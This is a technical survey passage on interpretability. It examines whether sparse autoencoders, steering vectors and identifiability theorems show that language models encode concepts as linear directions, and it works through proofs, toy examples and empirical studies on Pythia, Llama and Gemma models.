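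In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found that passing a steering vector through a sparse autoencoder gives misleading answers. They computed a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, and passed it through a GemmaScope autoencoder. As a control, they passed in a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active features were the same for both. The most active, feature 4888, was 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros, so almost all of its activity came from a constant that the encoder adds to every input.

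Ordinary activations all contain a large negative component along feature 4888, whatever the text, and the constant of 86.20 cancels it. Subtracting one activation from another removes this shared component, so the constant no longer cancels anything. Making the steering vector longer does not restore the component.

The autoencoder's inability to output negative values causes a separate problem. Of the features that were active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2 percent were more active on the undesired side, so the steering vector should reduce them. The autoencoder can only output zero for such a feature or assign the change to a different one. For example, feature 14004 was active on the undesired answers but not on the desired ones. The directions of features 14004 and 3517 have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so moving away from feature 14004 also meant moving towards feature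 3517. The autoencoder therefore showed feature 3517 as active, although it was rarely active on either set of answers.

A sparse shift autoencoder avoids both problems because it trains on difference vectors and allows negative entries. Mayne and colleagues instead suggest keeping the existing autoencoder, encoding the two texts of each pair separately, and subtracting the codes. Every input is then an ordinary activation and the differences can be negative, but the errors of the two encodings add up.

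Neither remedy establishes whether the features are correct. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder near-identifiable if repeated training on the same distribution yields nearly the same feature vectors and codes. It proves that some autoencoders are near-identifiable when their feature vectors satisfy an approximate form of the restricted isometry property, which roughly means that any small set of them is close to perpendicular. But an autoencoder can be near-identifiable without recovering the true concepts. In the yes-or-no example, training could return a₁ + a₂ every time.

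Joshi and colleagues argue that language models violate such geometric conditions because concepts like truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated. But correlation between concepts in text does not determine the angle between their directions. The directions can be perpendicular even if the concepts occur in the same texts, or nearly coincide even if the concepts vary independently, so the argument needs evidence about the directions themselves. Support variability has the advantage of placing no condition on these angles.

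### Concepts that mediate behavior

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from differences in a model's behavior instead of differences between texts. It defines a causal differentiating concept as a direction in the activations that must change for the model to behave differently, and proposes an unsupervised algorithm to find such directions. For example, if a model refuses one request and answers another, the relevant concepts are those that would have to change to turn the refusal into an answer. Topic and style don't count if they don't affect the behavior, even when they vary from text to text. This could help with pairs that are easy to collect but differ in many ways unrelated to the behavior a researcher wants to steer. However, according to Joshi and colleagues, the method does not produce steering vectors.

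## What next-token prediction fixes in a model's representation

Two training runs of the same language model start from different random weights and end with different activations, so a difference vector computed in one run could be specific to that run. One way to check is to work out which features of the representation the model's next-token probabilities determine. They determine a feature if all models with the same probabilities share it; otherwise, something else in training produced it.

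### Two models with the same probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved the basic result in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Suppose two models share a vocabulary, have context vectors of the same dimension D, and have the same next-token probabilities after every text. Let λ and γ be the first model's context and token vectors, and λ̃ and γ̃ the second's.

Fix one token y₀ and compare every other token with it. The log-odds between two tokens are a dot product in the softmax formula, and the two models agree on the log-odds, so

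λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = λ̃(x)·(γ̃(y) − γ̃(y₀))

for every text x and token y. Now choose D tokens and make their differences from y₀ the columns of a matrix, L for the first model and L̃ for the second. The D equations combine into one:

Lᵀλ(x) = L̃ᵀλ̃(x).

The two matrices are the same for every text. If L is invertible, then λ(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀλ̃(x), so the first model's context vectors are a linear function of the second's. If the first model's context vectors also span the whole D-dimensional space, this function has to reach every point of the space, which makes it invertible. Calling its inverse M, we get

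λ̃(x) = Mλ(x) for every text x.

Substituting this into the first equation shows that the token differences are multiplied by the matrix (M⁻¹)ᵀ. Yao and colleagues' rules for a change of coordinates have the same form, with context differences transforming like steering vectors and token differences like probe vectors. Only differences between token vectors appear because adding the same vector to every token vector leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

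The proof relied on the diversity condition, which requires the first model's token differences and its context vectors each to span the whole space. The spanning token differences provide an invertible L. The condition requires at least D + 1 tokens, which language models easily have. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Having enough tokens doesn't guarantee that their differences span the space, but Roeder and colleagues argue that with randomly initialized weights, the probability that they don't is zero.

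A near failure is more likely and can matter almost as much. Suppose the token differences have a component of at most 0.001 along some direction. Moving a context vector one unit along that direction then changes no log-odds by more than 0.001. The theorem still applies if the two models' predictions match exactly, but a tiny mismatch would allow a large difference in their representations.

### What happens to pairs

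If two texts have the difference vector v in the first model, they have the difference vector Mv in the second. Because M is an invertible linear map, it keeps parallel vectors parallel, so if the difference vectors of many pairs are parallel in one model, they are parallel in every equivalent model. M can change the lengths of vectors and the angles between vectors that aren't parallel.

The two-concept model shows both effects. Treat its activations as context vectors, and let M be the inverse of A, so that the equivalent model's context vector is simply (c₁, c₂):

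| Quantity | Original model | Equivalent model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors of two pairs that raise language by 1 and 2 | (0.5, 1) and (1, 2) | (0, 1) and (0, 2) |
| Ratio of their lengths | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the shorter one | 1.12 | 1 |
| Cosine between the sentiment and language directions | 0.45 | 0 |

Next-token probabilities therefore don't determine whether the directions for sentiment and language are at right angles. That depends on the inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles, and choosing one requires a further argument.

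Adding a contrastive steering vector at the last layer has the same effect in both models if both vectors are computed from the same pairs and scaled by the same multiplier. In the first model, adding v to λ(x) changes the log-odds between two tokens by the dot product of v with the difference between their unembedding vectors. In the second model, the steering vector is Mv and the unembedding difference is multiplied by (M⁻¹)ᵀ. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, so the log-odds change by the same amount.

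Procedures that rely on lengths or angles can steer two models differently even when the models make identical predictions. In the original model, projecting the language direction out of the confounded vector (1.5, 1) overcorrects and lowers language. In the equivalent model, the confounded vector is (1, 1) and the language direction is (0, 1), so the same projection gives (1, 0), which changes only sentiment. Comparing two steering vectors after scaling them to the same length has the same problem, because M can stretch them by different factors.

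The confounded vector reappears in the equivalent model as (1, 1) and still raises language along with sentiment. Agreement between training runs is therefore no evidence that a direction is unconfounded. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name these two properties in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. A representation is statistically identifiable if training produces the same one every time, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden variables that generated the data. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues establishes only statistical identifiability. It assumes nothing about concepts and would also apply to a model trained on random strings.

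### Directions that the predictions leave free

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or have context vectors of different dimensions. Suppose one model's context vectors are (c₁, c₂), where c₁ represents sentiment and c₂ represents language. A second model's context vectors are (c₁, c₂, c₁c₂), and its token differences match the first model's in the first two entries and are zero in the third. The third entry of the context vector adds nothing to the dot products with these differences, so the two models make identical predictions.

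Now raise sentiment by one unit in an English text (c₂ = 0) and in a French text (c₂ = 1):

| Text | Difference vector with two numbers | Difference vector with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| French | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

The difference vectors are parallel in the first model and 45 degrees apart in the second. If we ignore the third coordinate, they are parallel in both. A third model could store c₁² or random noise in that coordinate instead and still make the same predictions.

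This coordinate is free because the token differences have no component along it, but a direction can also be free because the context vectors have no component along it. In an example by Marconato and colleagues, the context vectors lie in the plane of the first and second axes, and the token differences lie in the plane of the first and third, so only the first axis contributes to their dot products. They define a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions that contribute to these dot products. It is 1 in this example and 2 in the example with sentiment and language. In general, it is the dimension of the space spanned by the context vectors, minus the dimension of its subspace orthogonal to every token difference.

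Their main theorem is that two models have the same next-token distribution exactly when they are extended-linearly equivalent. Extended-linear equivalence means that the models have the same effective complexity and that invertible linear maps take the contributing parts of one model's context vectors and token differences to those of the other. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. Under the diversity condition there are no remaining parts, and for models of the same dimension the theorem reduces to the one by Roeder and colleagues.

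A free component of a steering vector does no harm at the last layer, since it changes no probability, but it can matter if the model uses the vector for something else. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) considers models that feed their internal vectors back in as input instead of first choosing a token. These vectors can drift along free directions even if the model predicts the next token perfectly, so good predictions on ordinary text don't guarantee that the model will behave well when its vectors are fed back in.

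### Properties of all equivalent models or none

Parallel difference vectors are one linear property. Marconato and colleagues define another, relational linearity, by adding a question to a text. Let s be a text, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and q a question about it, such as "Is the text written in English?". Write sq for the text followed by the question. In the simplest case, a model represents q linearly if there are a fixed matrix B and vector b with

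λ(sq) = Bλ(s) + b for every text s.

The effect of asking the question is then the same linear operation on every text. Let g be the "yes" token vector minus the "no" token vector. The log-odds of "yes" after the question are

λ(sq)·g = λ(s)·Bᵀg + b·g.

So Bᵀg is a reading direction for the answer that works on the text alone, before the question is asked. This account does not require hidden concept values, because the model's own answers define the concept.

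Under the diversity condition, an equivalent model satisfies

λ̃(sq) = Mλ(sq) = (MBM⁻¹)λ̃(s) + Mb,

which is again a fixed matrix times the context vector plus a fixed vector. If one of the equivalent models represents the question linearly, all of them do, and if one does not, none does. The existence of a linear probe for the answer carries over in the same way.

Without the diversity condition, the all-or-none theorem needs two more assumptions. Token differences such as g must lie in the contributing part of the token space, and reading directions such as Bᵀg must lie in the contributing part of the context space. The model with three numbers shows why. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" to some question equal c₁c₂. A linear probe can read this from the third coordinate, but no linear function of (c₁, c₂) equals c₁c₂, so the model with only those two numbers lacks the property even though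 it gives the same answers. The added assumptions exclude this case because the probe reads a free direction.

Parallelism carries over within the contributing parts. Marconato and colleagues prove this for token differences and show what it means for predictions. The difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest" in the contributing part exactly when there is a constant β such that, after every text,

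log [P("easy") / P("easiest")] = β · log [P("lucky") / P("luckiest")].

The same reasoning applies to pairs of texts. Two difference vectors are parallel in the contributing part exactly when one edit's changes to the log-odds are a constant multiple of the other's across all pairs of tokens. In principle, one could therefore test whether text pairs share a direction at the last layer using only the output probabilities. The test is demanding because the same multiple must hold for every pair of tokens. For example, suppose "he" is changed to "she" in a sentence about a monarch and in one about a nurse. If the log-odds of "her" against "his" change twice as much in the monarch sentence as in the nurse sentence, those of "Victoria" against "Elizabeth" must also change twice as much.

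The theorem does not guarantee parallel vectors in the whole representation, yet researchers often see them in plots of it. These plots use principal component analysis, so large distortions along free directions would dominate them. Marconato and colleagues infer that these distortions are small in the plotted models. They suggest that the diversity condition may hold for those models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favors simpler representations.

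### Models that are only nearly the same

All these results assume that the two models' distributions are exactly equal. Two models would meet that assumption if they reproduced the distribution of the training text, but Marconato and colleagues give reasons why real models can't do this. A fixed number of dimensions limits which distributions a model can express, and softmax gives every sequence a positive probability, while some sequences never occur in real text. The models must also share a vocabulary, which models from different developers often don't.

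Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' distributions does not guarantee that their representations are nearly equivalent. This matters because minimizing the usual training loss amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's.

In their construction, one model's token vectors point outward like the spokes of a wheel, and each text's context vector lies near the spoke of its most likely next token. A second model reorders the spokes and moves each cluster of context vectors with its spoke. As the spokes get longer, both models give almost all the probability to the same token for each text, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. But the clusters have different neighbors in the two models, and for some reorderings no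 linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

Nielsen and colleagues checked this numerically with the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linearly related and 0 when they are linearly unrelated. Lengthening the token vectors from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation never rose above 0.001.

They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two classifiers had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, so similar performance doesn't ensure similar representations. The result is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal distributions, because the KL divergence between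 these two classifiers was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions also force ten classes into a ring, where their order matters far more than it would in a thousand dimensions.

The failure comes from unlikely tokens. If two tokens both have negligible probability after some text, two models can give very different odds between them while the KL divergence between their predictions stays close to zero. This happens often because only a few tokens are plausible in most contexts. So training should determine the log-odds of "queen" versus "king" much more precisely in sentences where a monarch could come next than in a recipe.

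A distance that also counts unlikely tokens does give a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues define one from the variance of differences in log-probability and prove that if it is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Dε, where D is the representation's dimension. Since the dissimilarity can't usefully exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2D), or about 0.0003 for 1,600 dimensions. For the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the threshold was 0.25 and the measured distance was about 1.55. More encouragingly, among networks the researchers trained on artificial data, wider ones learned closer distributions and more similar representations.

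A simpler distance appears in Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. It takes the squared gap between the two models' scores for each token, sums over the vocabulary, averages over texts and takes the square root. A small logit distance implies a high mean canonical correlation. The KL divergence limits the logit distance only if every token always has a probability of at least some τ, and then

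(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × (KL divergence).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that the factor's dependence on τ can't be improved by much.

The choice between KL divergence and logit distance matters when training a student model to imitate a teacher. In experiments with images, students trained to match the teacher's probabilities in KL divergence lost attributes that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained on the logit distance preserved them better. A linear concept direction in a large language model might therefore be missing from a smaller model that closely imitates its outputs, although these experiments did not test language models.

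Independently trained language models seem to have more similar representations than in the worst case. Nelson and colleagues compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The best linear map between the two representations left an average error of 0.131 of the representation's diameter. They call this excellent alignment, but a pair of masked autoencoders, which are models trained to fill in hidden parts of their input, reached 0.036. Restricting the Pythia map to rotations, reflections, shifts and a common scale raised the error only to 0.150. So the two runs also seem to share much of their lengths and angles, which can differ even between models that make equal predictions.

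### The last layer and the middle layers

The theorems start from the softmax formula, so they cover only the last layer. But researchers usually steer at earlier layers, as Turner and colleagues did.

The nonlinear layers between a middle layer and the output could undo a nonlinear change to the middle layer's activations. Suppose one model's middle activations are (c₁, c₂), where c₁ is sentiment, and another's are (c₁, c₂ + c₁²). If the second model's next layer subtracts the square of the first number from the second, everything after it can be the same in both models. With c₂ fixed, raising sentiment from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 changes the first model's activations by (1, 0) both times, but changes the second's by (1, 1) and (1, 3). So a model's predictions alone don't guarantee parallel differences in a middle layer. A real transformer layer may be unable to do this subtraction exactly,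 but in that case the architecture rules out the second model, not the predictions.

Roeder and colleagues compared layers across the four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. They reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation and measured the correlations between every pair of models. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers, as the theory predicts, although the four models differ in size and don't have equal distributions.

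Nielsen and colleagues described identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem in 2025, and Nelson and colleagues have since given a partial answer. Suppose that training determines the network's outputs, and that the layers after the one of interest stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two training runs then have the same activations at that layer, up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

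ε = C√(2L + L²),

where C doesn't depend on L. If L is 0, the match is exact and even angles are fixed, which is more than the theorem for the last layer provides. But the error shrinks slowly: the square root is 0.46 when later layers distort distances by 10 percent, and still 0.14 when they distort them by 1 percent.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but note that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. One reason to doubt it for language models is that a middle layer may hold information the model needs only several words later, such as the name of a character who is about to return. Two texts that differ in this information can have clearly different middle activations but almost the same next-token probabilities. The later layers must then shrink the distance between the two texts' representations, at least in the part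 of the context vector that affects the prediction.

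## Whether trained language models encode concepts linearly

Most of the methods so far, from averaging to the sparse shift autoencoder, assume the linear representation hypothesis, z = Ac. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* to prove that concepts that influence one another within and across tokens can be recovered. They acknowledge that the internal mechanisms of language models are nonlinear, but defend linearity as an approximation that many successful techniques rely on and that keeps the computation manageable.

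For clean pairs, z = Ac implies that changing one concept moves the activation in the same direction whatever the values of the other concepts, and that equal changes move it equally far. Two papers try to derive linearity from next-token training. Both give more support to the claim about direction than to the claim about distance.

### An argument from gradient descent

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang and colleagues start from a simple model of text with five premises:

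1. There are m hidden concepts, each with the value 0 or 1. They may depend on one another.
2. Every combination of values has its own token, so the next token reveals the value of every concept.
3. A text fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open.
4. The probabilities of the next token depend only on the concepts that the text fixes.
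5. The language model uses the softmax formula, and its training covers every combination of values and every way of fixing some concepts while leaving others open.

The second premise severely limits the number of concepts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows at most 15 yes-or-no concepts, because 16 would need 2^16 = 65,536 tokens.

Their first argument concerns texts that leave a concept open. Suppose that after every such text, the model's log-odds for a female word against its male counterpart equal the overall log-odds of female against male, as a well-trained model should learn if the concepts are independent. Then "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with each of these context vectors. The two token differences can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to all these vectors, and projecting out those directions makes them parallel.

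The projected difference only measures how common female words are overall. If they are as common as male words, the log-odds and the projected difference are both zero, and the conclusion is empty. The argument does not use texts that determine the gender, which are the ones a steering vector should imitate.

The second argument is about training on those texts. After a text that fixes the gender as female, the model should give "king" a probability of zero. A softmax probability approaches zero only as the log-odds keep growing, so training keeps lengthening the token differences. The direction in which these differences grow does not depend on their starting values.

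A small example shows why. Let the context vector be (1, 0) after a text that fixes the gender as female and (0, −1) after one that fixes it as male. A token difference (u, v), female minus male, has the dot products u and −v with these vectors, so the loss to minimize is e^(−u) + e^(−v). Gradient descent with small steps raises u at the rate e^(−u) and v at the rate e^(−v). Here are two token differences that start at right angles:

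| Training time | "queen" − "king" | "woman" − "man" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| 10 | (3.40, 2.40) | (2.40, 3.40) | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | (6.93, 6.91) | (6.91, 6.93) | 1.00 |

The larger coordinate grows more slowly, so the smaller one catches up, and both differences approach the direction (1, 1). Jiang and colleagues prove that the same happens for all token pairs that differ in the concept. If training also adjusts the context vectors, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other with equal lengths, the difference between the two context vectors also ends up parallel to the token differences.

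The proof covers a simplified part of training, in which two contexts fix only one concept. It also depends on probabilities of exactly zero, but a word is seldom impossible in real text. If the right probability is small but positive, the log-odds have a finite target, and training stops there. Suppose the right log-odds for "queen" against "king" are 7 after the female text and −3 after the male text, while those for "woman" against "man" are 5 and −5. The token differences then settle at (7, 3) and (5, 5), which are 22 degrees apart.

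In simulations that follow the premises with three to seven concepts, difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97, for both tokens and contexts. So the mechanism works beyond the simplified problem in the proof, at least on artificial data where words are ruled out completely.

There is also some evidence from real training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They trained linear probes for 12 concepts, such as part of speech. They then measured how much of the loss gradient, which shows which changes to an activation would affect the next-token loss most, lay in the subspace that each probe used, and compared this with the same measurement for probes trained on random labels.

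In Pythia-1B, the concept probes' subspaces had the larger share of the gradient in 90 percent of the measurements from step 64 onward. This share first peaked before the probe improved fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. Next-token training therefore seems to act on these subspaces. But the study used linear probes to define the concepts, so it couldn't have shown that a concept was nonlinear.

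### An argument from posterior probabilities

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive a different kind of linearity without relying on gradient descent. In their model, a hidden list c of discrete concept values generates both the text x and the next token y, and x and y are independent given c. They also assume that the language model's predictions match the true probabilities exactly and that its token vectors satisfy the diversity condition.

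The result is about the posterior P(c | x), which is the probability of each possible list of concept values given the text. The derivation is easiest if each token y is compatible with only one list, c(y), as in the second premise of Jiang and colleagues. Then

P(y | x) = P(c(y) | x) · P(y | c(y)).

The last factor doesn't depend on the text. Taking logarithms and comparing y with a fixed token y₀ gives

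λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = log P(c(y) | x) − log P(c(y₀) | x) + constant.

The left side is linear in the context vector and the right side is linear in the log posterior. The diversity condition provides enough such equations to solve for the context vector:

λ(x) = A[log P(c | x)] + b,

where the bracket contains the log posterior of every possible list, and A and b are the same for all texts.

Most words are compatible with many lists of concept values, and their theorem is meant to cover such words. The formula then has an extra term, and Liu and colleagues use three conditions to make it vanish:

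- The text and the next token together almost determine c. The probability that c isn't the likeliest list is ε, which approaches zero.
- The tokens used in the equations suggest nearly the same concepts as one another. The distance between P(c | y) and P(c | y₀) must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
- For every list c, log P(c | x, y) and log P(c | x, y₀) differ by at most δ, which also approaches zero.

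The third condition is much stronger than it looks, because it limits how much the text can influence the next token. By Bayes' rule, the difference it bounds equals the log-odds of y against y₀ given c, minus the log-odds of y against y₀ given x. The first term is the same for every text, so if the two terms never differ by more than δ, the log-odds given x can vary by at most 2δ between texts. As δ approaches zero, the extra term and the text's influence on the next token both disappear. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying to the concept lists relevant to the text, but their proof uses it for every list compatible with y₀.

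They also looked for evidence that the first two conditions hold in practice. They trained 27 probes on pairs of words, normalized the probes' outputs as a stand-in for the posterior, and estimated both ε and the distances. The distances ranged up to 0.29, and multiplying them by |log ε| gave at most 0.09. They took this as a sign that the extra term is negligible. But they estimated ε to be 0.75, and the theorem requires it to be near zero. The product was small because the logarithm of a number close to 1 is small. With the same distances and an ε of 0.01, the product would reach 1.35.

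The formula is therefore well supported when each token determines the concepts, but only suggestive otherwise. Like the argument from gradient descent, it applies only to the last layer.

### Log-odds in place of concept values

Suppose that the concepts have two values each and are independent given the text. The log posterior of a list is then a sum with one term per concept, and the formula simplifies to

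λ(x) = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + b,

where sₖ is the log-odds that concept k has the value 1, given the text. This looks like z = Ac, but the coordinate for sentiment measures how strongly the text implies that the sentiment is positive, not whether it is. Three clean pairs that go from negative to positive show the difference:

| P(positive) in the first text | P(positive) in the second text | Change in sentiment's value | Change in its log-odds |
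|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 9.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1 | 18.4 |

The three difference vectors are parallel, but the last is about four times as long as the first. Liu and colleagues derive the same dependence on certainty for yes-or-no concepts.

If all the pairs are clean, an average over unequal lengths still points in the right direction, although the pairs with the clearest texts count for more. Unequal lengths matter more when a nuisance concept varies, because it cancels only if its changes in log-odds sum to zero, even when its changes in value balance. Suppose that every pair raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 9.2, and that half the pairs go from English to French and half from French to English. The first half consists of long texts, which raise the log-odds of French by 18.4, and the second half consists of short texts, which lower them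 by only 9.2. The average is 9.2a₁ + 4.6a₂, so adding it raises the log-odds of French by half as much as those of positive sentiment. Balancing the number of pairs therefore works only if the texts are also equally clear about the nuisance concept.

With log-odds, shifts in yes-or-no concepts no longer have one fixed size, so they can satisfy the sparse shift autoencoder's assumption that sizes vary continuously. But the shifts may no longer be sparse. An edit can leave a review positive and still raise the probability of positive sentiment from 0.99 to 0.999, a shift of 2.3 in log-odds. If most edits slightly change the evidence for most concepts, hardly any concept stays exactly fixed. Support variability would then fail, because it requires pairs in which one concept changes and another does not.

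The simplified formula also needs the concepts to be independent given the text. Liu and colleagues argue that they nearly are when the text makes one list of concept values almost certain, because the KL divergence between the posterior and the product of the separate probabilities approaches zero. But a small KL divergence allows large errors in the log-probabilities of unlikely lists. For instance, two concepts might have the values (1, 1) with probability 0.98, (1, 0) and (0, 1) with probability 0.01 each, and (0, 0) with probability one in ten billion. The KL divergence from independence is only 0.0001, but the log-probability of (0, 0) is −23, compared with −9.2 if the concepts were independent. Such differences add a term to the formula that depends on both concepts. If this term changes between the texts of a pair, the direction of the difference vector for one concept can depend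 on the value of the other.

### The test with word pairs

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of their theorem on models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They took the 27 sets of word pairs that Park and colleagues had collected (2,024 pairs by their count) and computed two vectors for each set, the average difference vector and a vector from a linear probe trained to tell the two kinds of word apart. They scaled all the vectors to length one and took the dot product of every difference vector with every probe vector. They reasoned that if the theorem is right, the resulting 27-by-27 table should resemble the identity matrix, with values near 1 where the two vectors belong to the same concept and lower values elsewhere.

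The tables had roughly this form in all the model families. The pattern persisted when Liu and colleagues computed the difference vectors from half of each set and trained the probes on the other half. Probes trained on shuffled labels did not reproduce it. Liu and colleagues also found the pattern in eight new sets, including "good" and "bad" and "authentic" and "fake".

The version without the split was almost certain to succeed. A logistic regression that starts from zero takes its first step exactly along the difference between the two groups' means, so the method itself produces some agreement between the two vectors. Low values elsewhere in the table are also unsurprising, since two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

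The version with the split could have failed, because the vectors from the two halves would not have matched if the pairs in a set had no direction in common. Its success is evidence that these word pairs share directions in the context vectors as well as in the token vectors, where Park and colleagues had found them. But z = Ac and the log-posterior formula both predict shared directions, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

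The theory also allows a cosine below 1, because it requires the dot product to be 1 only before the vectors are rescaled. In the two-concept model, the reading direction and the concept direction for sentiment have a dot product of 1 but a cosine of 0.89. A more informative test would check whether difference vectors grow longer as the change in log-odds grows, because only the log-posterior formula predicts that.

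### Curves and clusters

A single direction can clearly fail to represent a concept with more than two values. For example, Engels and colleagues (2024) described a circular representation of weekdays. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Weekdays and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves.

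They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities and compared distances on the two. The table gives the correlation of two kinds of distance between activations with the distance along the output curve:

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

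Steering the model from one value to another along the curve moved the probability through the values in between, in order. Steering along a straight line made the probability jump between values that aren't neighbors, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single value of the concept.

These results count strongly against treating a day or an age as one number multiplied by one direction. Such a direction can't exist for days on a loop, because the seven steps from each day to the next return to the starting point. The difference vectors for those steps therefore add up to zero, and so a contrastive steering vector for "one day later" is zero if every day appears equally often.

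However, the results don't refute z = Ac, because c may contain a separate yes-or-no value for each day. The change from Tuesday to Friday is then the Friday direction minus the Tuesday direction. The hypothesis requires this difference to be the same in every context, and averages over many questions can't show whether it is. Straight-line steering from Tuesday to Friday ends at the Friday average by construction, so the odd behavior occurs only at intermediate strengths.

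The log-posterior formula would even predict a loop. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the model gives most of the probability to the correct day and most of the rest to its neighbors. Suppose a day's log-probability falls by 2 for each day that separates it from the correct answer. Each correct answer then has a list of seven log-probabilities. The lists for neighboring answers are 4.9 apart and those for answers three days apart are 10.6 apart, so the seven lists form a ring. The formula doesn't strictly apply at layer 28, but the example shows that a representation can be curved in a concept's values and still be linear in the log posterior.

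Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, define a concept as a dense cluster of activations instead of a direction. In nine models, a median of 45 percent of tokens belonged to some cluster, and the rest counted as noise. The share was about 65 percent in the early layers and 40 percent in the later ones. The clusters were useful for comparing layers. A layer's best match among its direct neighbors was 2.5 standard deviations above its average match, compared with 1.3 for a standard linear measure of similarity.

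The greater sensitivity suggests that linear comparisons miss some structure, but clusters are not evidence against concept directions. In the two-concept model, each text has one of two sentiments and one of two languages, so the texts form four clusters even though z = Ac holds exactly.

### Concepts that rarely occur apart

The theorems also assume enough variety, but "diversity" refers to two quite different requirements. The diversity condition that Liu and colleagues use concerns only the token vectors. A model with randomly initialized token vectors almost certainly meets this condition before training, so meeting it is not evidence that the training text is varied.

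The harder requirement is that concepts occur in enough combinations. Take two yes-or-no concepts and write z(c₁, c₂) for the activation of a text with those values. If z is linear, the four activations form a parallelogram, and

z(0, 1) = z(0, 0) + z(1, 1) − z(1, 0).

For two binary concepts, a linear formula can fit the activations for any three of the four combinations of values, so only the fourth tests the hypothesis. If texts with the values (0, 1) almost never occur, training hardly constrains their activations.

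Jiang and colleagues describe how, if the training contexts fix too few combinations of concepts, the tokens still separate into clusters, but the direction for the second concept depends on whether the first is 0 or 1. Learning from more kinds of context removes this dependence. They also report that representations remain linear in simulations with incomplete sets of contexts and concept combinations, so complete coverage is not always necessary.

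But those simulations are easier than real text in one important way. Each concept has the value 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, whatever the values of the concepts that influence it, so no concept comes close to determining another and every combination is reasonably common. Robustness in this setting is therefore little evidence of robustness for pairs of concepts that rarely appear without each other.

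Song and colleagues' theorem requires still more variety. With n concepts, each concept must take at least 4n distinct values that affect later concepts in sufficiently different ways. For 1,000 concepts, that means at least 4,000 values each. A yes-or-no concept has only two values, so it cannot meet this requirement, however much text is available.

Whether ordinary training text is varied enough probably depends on the concepts. A combination of concepts that occurs once in a million tokens occurs ten million times in a corpus of ten trillion tokens, which is plenty to learn from. But it has little effect on the average loss, since an error of 5 in the log-probability of those tokens raises the loss by only 0.000005. A model with spare capacity may learn the combination anyway, while a smaller one may not. Common grammatical concepts such as number and tense occur in nearly every combination,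 so the assumption is much safer for them than for a pair like harmfulness and subject matter.

Counterfactual pairs are most valuable for separating concepts that usually occur together, but training constrains a model's activations least for text that combines those concepts in unusual ways. For example, when a pair includes an article that describes one politician in adjectives meant for another, the difference vector depends on the model's activations for that unusual combination.

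## Comparing concept directions across contexts and tokens

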